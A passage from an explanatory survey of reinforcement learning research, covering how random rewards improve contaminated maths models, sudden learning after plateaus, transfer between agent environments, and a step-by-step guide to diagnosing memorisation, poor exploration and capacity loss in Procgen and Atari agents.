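Their explanation of how random rewards could favour memorised answers depends on clipping, GRPO's limit on how far one round of updates can change a token's probability. With the usual setting, updates stop pushing the probability up once it exceeds 1.2 times its old value, or down once it falls below 0.8 times that value. Random rewards push up and down equally often, so the pushes cancel out unless clipping removes more in one direction. A token with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which it cannot reach. Clipping can therefore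 remove only downward pushes, and the token tends to become more likely. A token at 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6 and usually stays between them, so clipping rarely affects it. Memorised answers consist mostly of high-probability tokens, so they would benefit most.

### Looking for the retrieval mechanism

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B for signs of this retrieval. They first measured perplexity, which shows how uncertain a model is about a text $y_1, \dots, y_T$ that follows a prompt $X$:

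$$\text{PPL} = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(y_t \mid X, y_{<t})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 1 means the model predicts every token with certainty, and a perplexity of 2 means it is as uncertain as if choosing between two equally likely tokens. During 150 steps of training with incorrect rewards, Qwen's perplexity fell on the answers to MATH-500 problems but rose on the full text. Both measures rose in Llama and OLMo, and Qwen's perplexity on LiveMathBench stayed high.

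To locate the change, Yan and colleagues copied internal activations from the trained model into the original one, layer by layer, and measured how much of the accuracy gain this reproduced. Copying the feed-forward parts worked better than copying the attention parts. It worked well up to layer 20 but failed at layer 21. They propose that layers 18 to 20 trigger retrieval of a memorised answer and that later layers adapt to this signal.

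They tested this by restoring the original feed-forward weights in some layers of the trained model. The table gives its accuracy on questions that the original model had got wrong and the trained model got right:

| Model | MATH-500 | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 98% | 88% |
| Layers 18–20 restored | 86% | 72% |
| Layers 21–22 restored | 92% | 78% |
| Original model | 78% | 50% |

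Restoring the original weights in layers 18 to 20 removed more than half of the improvement on MATH-500, while accuracy on LiveMathBench stayed at 70% in every condition. When the researchers kept the new weights only in layers 18 to 22, the model scored 46% on MinervaMath, less than the original model. These layers contribute to the improvement but don't produce it alone.

The researchers chose these questions because the original model had failed them, yet the last row of the table shows that it answered 78% of the MATH-500 ones correctly in this test. Many of the earlier failures were probably bad luck, and the model would have corrected them on a second attempt without any training.

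In another test, Yan and colleagues trained a simple classifier to flag questions that seemed to trigger retrieval, and weakened 50 neurons in layer 19 whenever it flagged one. It flagged 79 of 128 newly solved MATH-500 questions and none of the 130 questions from AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench. With this intervention, the model failed 19 of the 128 questions but still solved the other 109. This is good evidence that some gains depend on a mechanism specific to contaminated questions.

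### Random rewards without contamination

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute that clipping causes the gains. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. Switching clipping off often improved accuracy, and leaving it on could lower accuracy. Clipping made the model's outputs less varied, but accuracy could rise whether variety increased or decreased.

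Other models also improved. A Llama model trained to imitate a stronger reasoning model rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of training without clipping, although training later broke down. This gain doesn't rule out contamination, because the original Llama and the model it imitated both showed signs of having been trained on MATH-500. A smaller, weaker Qwen maths model did not make similar gains, though it may also have been contaminated.

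Chen and colleagues propose that stronger models benefit more because random rewards do less damage when most answers are correct. If $n_c$ of $G$ answers to a problem are correct, the average loss of useful signal compared with correct rewards is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta] = \frac{n_c\,(G - n_c)}{G}$$

With 16 answers, the loss is 4 if eight are correct and 1.75 if either fourteen or only two are correct. Random rewards give correct answers no advantage on average, so a small loss only means that correct rewards would also have provided little signal. The formula helps to explain why training is steadier in strong models, but not why those models improve.

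In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used random rewards to find out what a model is ready to learn. They studied OLMo-2, whose developers published copies saved throughout its training. They tested it on newly generated arithmetic word problems, so it couldn't have memorised the answers.

Early in OLMo-2's pretraining, neither correct nor random rewards helped much. By the end of pretraining, correct rewards raised accuracy by an average of 79.5 points from an initial 2.5%, while random rewards added only 4.3 points. OLMo-2 then went through mid-training, a further stage with more high-quality and task-focused text. Shortly after mid-training began, random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points from an initial 13.5%.

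That average gain came mostly from four of the eight runs. Across twelve copies saved during mid-training, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points in only three.

In another experiment, the researchers took the copy from the end of pretraining and the one from early mid-training, and trained both on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. They did this 16 times for each combination:

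| Copy that wrote the answers | Copy that learned from them | Average gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | End of pretraining | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| End of pretraining | Early mid-training | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Early mid-training | End of pretraining | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Early mid-training | Early mid-training | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

The later copy gained more from identical data, so the gain must depend on what the model had already learned as well as on the quality of the answers. The averages are a better guide than the best runs, because picking the best run requires knowing the correct answers.

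Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in one run. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. Random rewards may therefore just make the model more likely to use a way of answering that it already knows, a possibility the researchers acknowledge.

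Contamination and existing ability can both contribute to improvement. Qwen had clearly memorised many MATH-500 problems, whereas OLMo-2 improved on problems that couldn't have been in its training data. *Checking the Checkers* describes the dispute as unresolved, partly because the studies used different models, prompts and clipping settings.

### Sudden learning after a long plateau

If random rewards only bring out existing abilities, correct rewards might do little more. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, tested whether reinforcement learning can teach a model something it could not do before. They built a small programming language from Manufactoria, a 2010 puzzle game about sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry, and wrote new puzzles for it, so the solutions could not have been in the pretraining data.

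In one group of puzzles, the program has to accept every tape that contains a given colour sequence. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts at each. Training with a pass-or-fail reward did not improve the model, because GRPO compares the rewards of solutions to the same problem and every solution scored zero.

The researchers therefore began by giving partial credit for each test case a program passed. Progress soon stalled with almost no complete solutions, but when they switched back to pass-or-fail rewards, the model could now occasionally succeed. For about 450 steps, it solved less than 1% of the puzzles. Each step used 768 attempts, so a success rate of 0.5% would provide about four correct programs to learn from. The success rate then suddenly rose to nearly 100%, and the model could also solve the puzzles kept back for testing.

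Sun and colleagues call this grokking, but the model hadn't memorised its training puzzles beforehand, since it was failing on those too.

Partial credit didn't help with a harder group of puzzles, where the model never found a complete solution. Training on easier puzzles first could also work, but only if they required similar skills. Practice matching colour patterns prepared the model for the target puzzles, but equally difficult practice treating colours as binary digits did not.

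To measure transfer, the researchers trained the same model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. They used basic problems of six types, such as rotating containers or several balls at once. After a long plateau, its success rate on the training problems jumped to about 70%. It then solved the following shares of new problems:

| Test problems | Solved |
|---|---|
| Basic, as in training | 70–85% |
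| Easy (one level harder) | 50–75% |
| Medium | 15–50% |
| Hard | Under 10% |
| Certain new combinations of trained skills | 60–70% |
| Unusual motion, such as a path that repeats forever | Near 0% |

The model could combine skills it had practised separately, so it had learned more than the solutions to its training problems. But it couldn't solve problems that needed a different kind of solution.

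### Training in one environment and testing in another

Language models can also act as agents that carry out tasks such as shopping online or searching for information. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in one of four environments and tested it in the others. The environments were WebShop (a simulated online shop), Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based simulation) and SciWorld (laboratory experiments).

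The untrained model almost never succeeded in SciWorld, so the researchers first gave it examples from every environment except Sokoban. The table shows success rates before and after reinforcement learning:

| Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 21.9% | 38.3% | 14.1% | 18.0% |
| ALFWorld | 82.5% | 30.5% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| WebShop | 17.0% | 67.0% | 9.0% | 13.8% |
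| Sokoban | 20.0% | 34.0% | 49.8% | 13.0% |
| SciWorld | 19.8% | 35.8% | 12.0% | 38.2% |

Training in any environment improved performance there and reduced it in all the others. Training in SciWorld or Sokoban caused the smallest losses overall, and training in ALFWorld caused the largest.

Two properties of the training environment seemed to predict how well agents transferred to other environments. One was how much information the agent had to read at each step, measured by text length. The other was how much planning the task required, measured by the average number of steps, with failed attempts counted as 50. Sokoban and SciWorld scored fairly high on both, while WebShop needed less planning and ALFWorld had much shorter descriptions. Realism mattered less, as agents trained on Sokoban's abstract puzzles did better in SciWorld than those trained on ALFWorld's household tasks. With only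 four environments, many other differences could explain the ranking, and Liu and colleagues call the evidence indicative.

They tested one of the properties directly by adding irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to the descriptions in half of the training episodes. This improved success in other environments in 11 of 15 comparisons, including those with a model that had not received the initial examples. In the version shown in the table, the largest gain was for the model trained in WebShop, whose success rate in ALFWorld rose from 17.0% to 25.8% with the extra text. Like varied backgrounds in video games, irrelevant text may teach an agent to ignore details that don't matter.

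Writing out its reasoning before each action also helped the agent in most of the other environments. After ALFWorld training without this step, it succeeded in 1.0% of WebShop tasks, compared with 30.5% when it reasoned.

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, found slightly better transfer with Qwen2.5 models of 3 and 7 billion parameters. Their five environments were WebShop, ALFWorld, the question-answering task SearchQA, the crafting game TextCraft and the grid world BabyAI. On average, training in one environment raised the smaller model's score there by 51 points and the larger model's by 41, but raised their scores in the other environments by only 3.3 and 3.4 points. Liu and colleagues may have seen losses instead because their starting models had already been trained in some of the test environments, which left more room for their scores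 to fall.

Training the larger model only on easy WebShop tasks raised its score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5, so the agents hadn't simply memorised their training tasks. Much less of what the model learned carried over to environments with different observations and actions.

Transfer worked better when two environments required similar skills. Training in SearchQA raised the larger model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1. In one example, the original model pasted the entire shopping request into the search box, while the trained model searched for the key details.

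Training in BabyAI lowered the same model's WebShop score to 10.3. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the agent came to depend on this list. That can't be the full explanation, because the same training raised the smaller model's WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4.

Training in several environments one after another caused little forgetting in most cases. After learning WebShop and then TextCraft, the larger model scored 86.3 in WebShop, almost the same as before, and 82.5 in TextCraft, slightly higher than with TextCraft training alone. Training in all five environments in sequence worked about as well as training in them together, although the model forgot more of what it had learned in ALFWorld and SearchQA.

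## How to tell memorisation from other failures

An agent that does badly in new levels may have memorised its training levels, or it may have learned very little anywhere. The two problems need different remedies. More training levels can help an agent that memorises, but not one that never finds a reward or whose network can no longer learn. A good first step is to compare the agent with a uniformly random policy, first on the training levels and then on held-out ones:

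| Training return | Held-out return | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Near the random floor | Near the random floor | Exploration, optimisation, network size, capacity loss or missing information |
| Well above the floor | Near the floor | Memorisation or reliance on irrelevant features |
| Well above the floor | Above the floor but clearly below the training return | A mixture of general skill and memorisation, or harder held-out levels |
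| Somewhat above the floor | About the same as the training return | Incomplete learning |

Programming mistakes can produce any of these patterns, so they are worth ruling out early. *Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer* (2024) describes software that compares a program's TD targets with the correct formula and checks the network's weights, activations and gradients for common faults.

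### Eight games against the random floor

Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, compared trained agents with a random policy in eight Procgen games. For each game, Keshari trained six PPO agents on 200 levels for 8 million steps, about a third of the usual length. Three used the IMPALA network and three used a variant that combines features at several scales. The random policy played the same selection of levels as the agents, with the same code.

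Keshari also compared two ways of choosing actions. An agent can sample from its policy's probabilities, as PPO does during training, or it can always take the most probable action, which is known as greedy selection. The table shows average returns on held-out levels, and the gap between training and held-out returns with sampled actions:

| Game | Random floor | Sampled | Greedy | Gap (sampled) |
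|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 | −0.23 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 | 1.22 |
| BigFish | 0.84 | 2.82 | 3.19 | 1.58 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 | 0.02 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 | 1.55 |
| Dodgeball | 0.47 | 1.09 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| BossFight | 0.09 | 1.36 | 2.28 | 0.34 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 | 1.54 |

Miner and Heist have almost the same gap, but their agents performed very differently on new levels. With sampled actions, the Miner agents scored five times as much as the random policy, so much of what they had learned carried over. The Heist agents did no better than random play. Heist gives a reward of 10 for a solved level and nothing otherwise, so the scores imply that the agents solved about 29% of new levels, compared with 32% for the random policy.

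In CoinRun, the agents scored only 5.7 out of 10 on both training and new levels. The gap of 0.02 is small because they had learned little, so it isn't evidence of good generalisation. Beating random play is also a low standard. The blind agent from the original Procgen study earns 5 in CoinRun, only slightly less than these agents. In Dodgeball, they beat random play but scored less than the blind agent's 1.5. Reporting the blind agent's return as well helps to separate real skill from a few generally useful moves.

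With only six agents per game, the results for BigFish and BossFight were too variable to show a clear advantage over random play. The agents were also weak by Procgen standards. Keshari suggests this was partly because the training code didn't rescale rewards and ran only 16 copies of the game in parallel.

### What longer training changed

Keshari trained further agents for 25 million steps in three of the games:

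| Game | Steps | Training return | Held-out return | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 8 million | 18.12 | 18.35 | −0.23 |
| StarPilot | 25 million | 29.98 | 27.87 | 2.11 |
| FruitBot | 8 million | 24.10 | 22.89 | 1.22 |
| FruitBot | 25 million | 26.88 | 20.96 | 5.92 |
| Heist | 8 million | 4.42 | 2.88 | 1.54 |
| Heist | 25 million | 6.94 | 3.00 | 3.94 |

The gap grew in all three games, but held-out returns rose in StarPilot, fell in FruitBot and stayed the same in Heist. The gap can therefore grow while generalisation improves, if the agent improves on all levels but more on its training levels.

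Heist also shows how the diagnosis can change during training. After 8 million steps, the agents' return on training levels was not clearly above the random floor of 3.54, so the first question would have been why they were hardly learning. In the longer runs, after 25 million steps, agents were well above the floor on training levels but still at the floor on new ones, which suggests memorisation or reliance on irrelevant features. The longer runs also used 256 parallel copies of the game instead of 16, so the extra steps may not be the only reason for the difference.

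In Heist, the random policy scored 3.54 on training levels and 3.15 on held-out ones. A random policy can't memorise anything, so the difference must come from chance or from easier training levels, and here it is small enough to be chance. Testing a random policy on both sets of levels takes little compute and can show whether one set is much easier than the other.

### Sampled and greedy actions

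In Miner, the same networks scored 5.93 with sampled actions and 0.60 with greedy ones, which is below the 1.17 scored by a random policy. A researcher who tested only greedy actions would have concluded that the agents had learned nothing that worked in new levels.

A greedy agent, which always takes its most probable action, may do badly because it gets stuck. Suppose an agent facing a wall gives a 35% probability to walking into it and 30% to the move around it. If it is greedy, it will keep walking into the wall, but if it samples its actions, it will get around the wall after about three tries.

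Another possible explanation is that several of Procgen's 15 actions do the same thing in a given game. In Miner, three different actions all move the character right. If each has a probability of 15% and moving up has 20%, the agent goes right 45% of the time when it samples, but always goes up when it greedily picks the most probable action. Keshari tested this explanation by adding up the probabilities of equivalent actions before picking the most probable. This didn't help in Miner or Heist, so getting stuck seems the more likely cause, although the test could not prove it.

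Greedy selection is sometimes better. It raised the held-out return in FruitBot and in most of the BossFight runs. No fixed correction can convert one kind of score into the other, so a report needs to state which kind it gives.

Keshari examined the published code of twelve Procgen projects from 2019 to 2025. Eleven tested agents on held-out levels, and all eleven sampled the actions of their policy-gradient agents. In nine of these, the evaluation code inherited sampling from a default setting or from the training code. Six projects reported a running average of test returns collected during training, which mixes results from several versions of the agent. None of the projects used different procedures for training and held-out levels, and Keshari doesn't claim that any published result is wrong.

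The choice of test levels can also affect the result. Procgen picks them at random unless the researcher fixes a seed. When Keshari compared the two networks' returns on three different selections of held-out Heist levels, the p-value ranged from 0.028 to 0.27, so a researcher using only one selection might or might not have found a significant difference.

### Why policy entropy is a poor guide

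Researchers often monitor a policy's entropy to see whether training has settled. With 15 actions, the maximum entropy is $\ln 15 = 2.71$ nats, and an agent close to it seems to be still acting at random. Keshari tried treating entropy above 2.0 nats as a warning sign. This flagged six of the eight games, but in four of those six the agents clearly outperformed random play on new levels.

Equivalent actions are one reason for the false alarms. An agent that always moves right, but chooses equally among three actions that all move right, has an entropy of $\ln 3 = 1.10$ even though its behaviour is completely predictable. In Miner, the average entropy was 2.08, and combining equivalent actions reduced it to 0.72. Across the eight games, 32% to 66% of the entropy came from choices between equivalent actions.

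PPO's entropy bonus also keeps entropy high, and acting unpredictably can be sensible in an unfamiliar level. Low entropy doesn't guarantee skill either, because an agent can consistently choose bad actions. Entropy is therefore at most a reason to compare the agent's score with that of a random policy.

### When the training return is low

If an agent is close to the random floor even on its training levels, memorisation can't be the main problem. One possibility is that the agent rarely reaches a reward. Another is that it reaches rewards but fails to learn from them. Berseth (2025), in *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, separates the two by comparing the agent's usual return with the average of its best 5% of episodes:

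$$\text{shortfall} = \frac{V_{\text{best}} - V_{\text{policy}}}{V_{\text{best}} - V_{\text{initial}}}$$

Here $V_{\text{initial}}$ is the return before training. A shortfall near 0 means the agent usually plays as well as in its best episodes, so low returns suggest poor exploration. A shortfall near 1 means the agent has had good episodes but hasn't learned to repeat them. On five Atari games, DQN and PPO had a shortfall of about 0.68. In Montezuma's Revenge, the usual return stayed near zero although some episodes had much higher returns. An added reward for visiting unfamiliar states improved returns but widened the difference between usual and best play, and so did a larger network in two Atari games.

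However, the best episodes may just have been lucky. In the earlier example of ten mazes, the random policy succeeds in 7% of episodes, so its best 5% are all successes even though it has no skill to lose. Berseth partly addressed this problem by using deterministic games, where replaying the best sequence of moves always reproduces its score. In games with generated levels, the best episodes may come from the easiest levels, so the comparison should use repeated attempts at the same level.

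A denser reward is a more direct test of exploration. If an agent learns once it gets partial credit for progress, its network and optimiser can at least learn the easier version of the task. But partial credit also changes the task, and in Montezuma's Revenge even made-up rewards helped keep a network's features active. To separate the reward's effect on the network from its effect on exploration, a researcher can train the old network and a fresh one on the same experience. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses small tasks that each test one ability. Its exploration task, Deep Sea, is a grid in which the agent has to make the right choice at every step to reach the reward. With two options per step and 20 steps, random play succeeds about once in a million attempts. Among the agents tested, only one, which was designed for efficient exploration, did well as the grid grew.

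An agent may also fail because it lacks information it needs. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), agents had to choose between two paths at a fork that looked the same in two versions of a task, although the correct path differed. Always choosing the same path would succeed half the time. A DQN agent without memory succeeded only 19% of the time, because conflicting experience from the two versions kept it from settling on either path. When it could also see its previous state and action, its success rate rose to 88%. If identical observations sometimes require different actions, adding memory is the natural test.

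To test whether a network is too small, researchers can enlarge it. *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (2026) found that enlarging the representation made little difference. It trained networks to predict their own future representations of a scene, then tested whether those representations contained a feature needed for control. With 16 numbers in the representation, a simple classifier identified the feature with 51% accuracy, close to chance. With 1,024 numbers, accuracy was only 56%. Adding a reward signal to the training raised accuracy to 100% even at the smallest size, so the training objective was at fault.

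A negative result from a larger network is harder to interpret when that network is also harder to train, as was the case with plain networks for robot control. A fair test of network size therefore needs a design that trains stably and a batch size chosen separately for each network. Value estimates far above the largest possible return are a sign of instability.

### Testing for capacity loss

An agent that learns well at first and then stops may have lost capacity to fit new targets. One test is to train the saved network and a fresh one on the same new targets and compare their errors. This shows whether the saved network has become worse at learning, but not whether that limits the agent's score.

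Nikishin, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection*, developed a test that works in the game itself. They freeze the last layers of the network, $h_\theta$, and add two identical copies of those layers with new random weights. The output becomes

$$h_\theta(z) + h_{\theta'_1}(z) - h_{\theta'_2}(z)$$

where $z$ is the output of the earlier layers. Only the first new copy learns. If the old layers output 5 and each new copy outputs 0.3, the total is $5 + 0.3 - 0.3 = 5$, so the agent's behaviour doesn't change at first. If training then raises the first copy's output to 1.3, the total becomes 6. The number of trainable parameters stays the same. A reset, in contrast, abruptly changes what the agent does and therefore what it explores.

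The researchers tried this on double DQN agents in 57 Atari games. Four of the games show how to read the result:

| Game | Before the change | After the change | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | Stopped improving | Final return doubled | Severe capacity loss |
| Space Invaders | Improved more and more slowly | Improved faster late in training | Gradual capacity loss |
| Assault | Stopped improving | No difference | Poor exploration |
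| Robotank | Improved steadily | No difference | No sign of capacity loss |

Assault changes at a score of about 2,800 and then requires an action that wasn't useful before. The agents got stuck there because they hadn't discovered that action. Repeating the test at different points in training also shows when the problem begins. It seemed to start at around 25 million frames in Phoenix and around 100 million in Space Invaders.

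Nikishin and colleagues call capacity loss their best interpretation of the improvements, since no experiment measures it perfectly. They prefer this test to feature rank because earlier research had found only a weak correlation between rank and performance. The same method can also show which part of an agent has the problem. *Revisiting Plasticity in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) renewed the policy and value networks separately and found that the value network was mainly responsible for slow learning in robot control from images.

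### Separating the errors in Q-learning

In a complete agent, a small network, too little data and moving targets can all make value estimates worse at the same time. Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms*, separated these problems using eight small tasks in which they could calculate the true values. They trained networks in rounds:

$$Q_{t+1} = \Pi_\mu(\mathcal{T}Q_t), \qquad \mathcal{T}Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big]$$

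The operation $\mathcal{T}$ computes the TD targets from the current estimates, and $\Pi_\mu$ fits the network to those targets, with $\mu$ setting how much each state and action counts. The researchers started with an ideal version and made it more realistic one step at a time:

| Version | Data | Remaining sources of error |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Every state and action, with known outcomes | The network and the TD targets |
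| Sampled | A limited number of new experiences | The above, plus too little data |
| Replay | Experiences stored from earlier policies | The above, plus outdated data; similar to DQN |

The test of network size used the exact version and compared the values each network learned with the best approximation it could represent. Small networks learned values much less accurate than that approximation, possibly because a network has to represent every intermediate set of values on the way to the final one. A network may therefore be large enough to represent the solution but too small to reach it by TD learning.

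One study measured overfitting by recording the sequence of values from one training run, then fitting networks to that sequence with different amounts of data. Less data led to larger errors across the whole task, and reusing stored experience reduced these errors. Too many updates on each experience also lowered returns. Larger networks still did better overall, because the errors caused by a small network outweighed the extra overfitting in a large one. Stopping each round of training at the ideal moment improved returns modestly, but finding that moment requires knowing the true values or returns.

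They tested moving targets by slowing them down:

$$\mathcal{T}^\alpha Q = \alpha\,\mathcal{T}Q + (1-\alpha)\,Q$$

With $\alpha = 1$ the targets change at full speed, and with $\alpha = 0.1$ they move a tenth of the way in each round. Full speed usually gave the fastest learning and the best final result. Slower targets helped slightly, and only in the two smallest networks, with 4 or 16 units per layer. This agrees with the later passive-critic experiment, in which poor targets harmed small networks most. The advantage of full speed seems to conflict with the evidence that moving targets make neurons dormant, but that damage builds up over long training on Atari games and may not have appeared in these small tasks.

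In the experiments on small test tasks, estimates grew out of control only 0.9% of the time. Later robot-control agents with large plain networks had far more trouble with this, so a problem that is rare in small tasks can be common elsewhere. The main advantage of the small tasks is that the researchers could remove one source of error completely and see how much the result improved.

### When only the held-out return is low

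If an agent does well on training levels but not on new ones, the most useful test is usually to train it on more levels. A higher return on new levels suggests that the agent had relied on details of particular training levels. If the return doesn't rise, all the training levels may share a misleading pattern, such as a coin that is always at the right-hand end.

Researchers can test which pattern the agent uses by editing its observations, for example by swapping the backgrounds of two training levels. An agent that responds to the layout should still succeed, while one that recognises levels by their backgrounds may follow the route for the wrong level. Swapping familiar backgrounds is better than inventing new ones, because any unfamiliar image might confuse the agent. For larger changes to the game, researchers can train a second agent on the altered version to see whether the task has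 become harder.

Training an agent on random rewards shows how many levels it can memorise, but not whether it memorised levels when trained on the true rewards.

The table brings the tests together:

| Symptom | Test | How to read the result |
|---|---|---|
| Training return is low and even the best episodes are poor | Give a denser reward | Improvement suggests that the agent rarely found the original reward |
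| Training return is low but some episodes go well | Compare usual and best play on the same level | A lasting difference suggests trouble learning from good experience, if luck can't explain it |
| Identical observations need different actions | Add memory | Improvement means the agent lacked information |
| Training return is low from the start | Use a larger network that trains stably | Improvement suggests that the original was too small |
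| Training return stops rising | Refit the old network and a fresh one to the same new targets, or renew the last layers | Capacity loss is likely if the fresh network learns better or the renewed agent improves |
| Only the held-out return is low | Train on more levels | A higher held-out return suggests reliance on details of particular levels |
| Only the held-out return is low | Edit or swap parts of the observation | A sharp drop suggests reliance on the changed part |
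| Only the held-out return is low | Randomise the rewards in each training level | A high training return shows that the agent can memorise that many levels |
| Held-out return stays low after early training on poor or limited data | Train a fresh network to copy the agent | A higher held-out return suggests that early training left poor features behind |

### Predicting generalisation from the weights

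All these tests require further training or play. Moulin and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging weights signals*, asked whether the weights of a trained network are enough to predict its return in new levels. They trained many PPO agents in a simple maze environment called Minigrid and 3,000 in CoinRun, measured each agent's return in hundreds of new levels, and trained two kinds of predictor on the results. One read all the weights as if they were an image. The other used only summary statistics for each layer, such as the variance and the largest weight. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual returns:

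| Predictor | Minigrid | CoinRun |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 0.941 | 0.423 |
| Summary statistics | 0.885 | 0.568 |

The Minigrid result is impressive, but even the better CoinRun predictor accounts for only about a third of the variation between agents. The most useful statistics also differed between the two environments, so a predictor trained in one probably wouldn't work in the other.

The predictors may partly measure how much an agent has learned rather than how well its skills carry over. The CoinRun agents trained for only 150,000 steps, so many had probably learned little, and the paper doesn't check whether training return would predict held-out return just as well. Minigrid has few distinct mazes, so the researchers added random noise to the observations to make the test mazes new. Some test mazes may therefore have had the same layout as a training maze.

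Moulin and colleagues also added the predicted score to PPO's training objective, so training favoured weights predicted to generalise well. In both environments, 30 agents trained this way had higher average returns in new levels than 30 ordinary agents. This result is better evidence that the weights contain useful information, because it relies on measured returns. But building the predictor requires a large collection of agents with known held-out returns, so testing a single failing agent on held-out levels takes much less work.

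### When several causes act at once

Most of these tests change one thing at a time, which can miss problems that occur together. Suppose an agent has too few training levels and also loses capacity during training. With invented numbers, its held-out return out of 10 might be:

| | 200 levels | 2,000 levels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Periodic resets of the last layers | 3.3 | 7.5 |

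If the network gets more levels but no resets, it stops learning before it can benefit from the variety. Resets alone only help it learn the same 200 levels more thoroughly, so a researcher who tried each remedy separately would probably reject both. Wang and colleagues saw a real interaction of this kind in their goal-reaching robots, where a deep network learned much more than a shallow one, but only from experience that a deep agent had collected.

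Fixing another failure can also lead to memorisation. If a denser reward helps an agent master its training levels, the agent may then begin to memorise them, opening a gap between the training and held-out returns. After any change that raises the training return, it is worth measuring the held-out return again and comparing both with the random floor.
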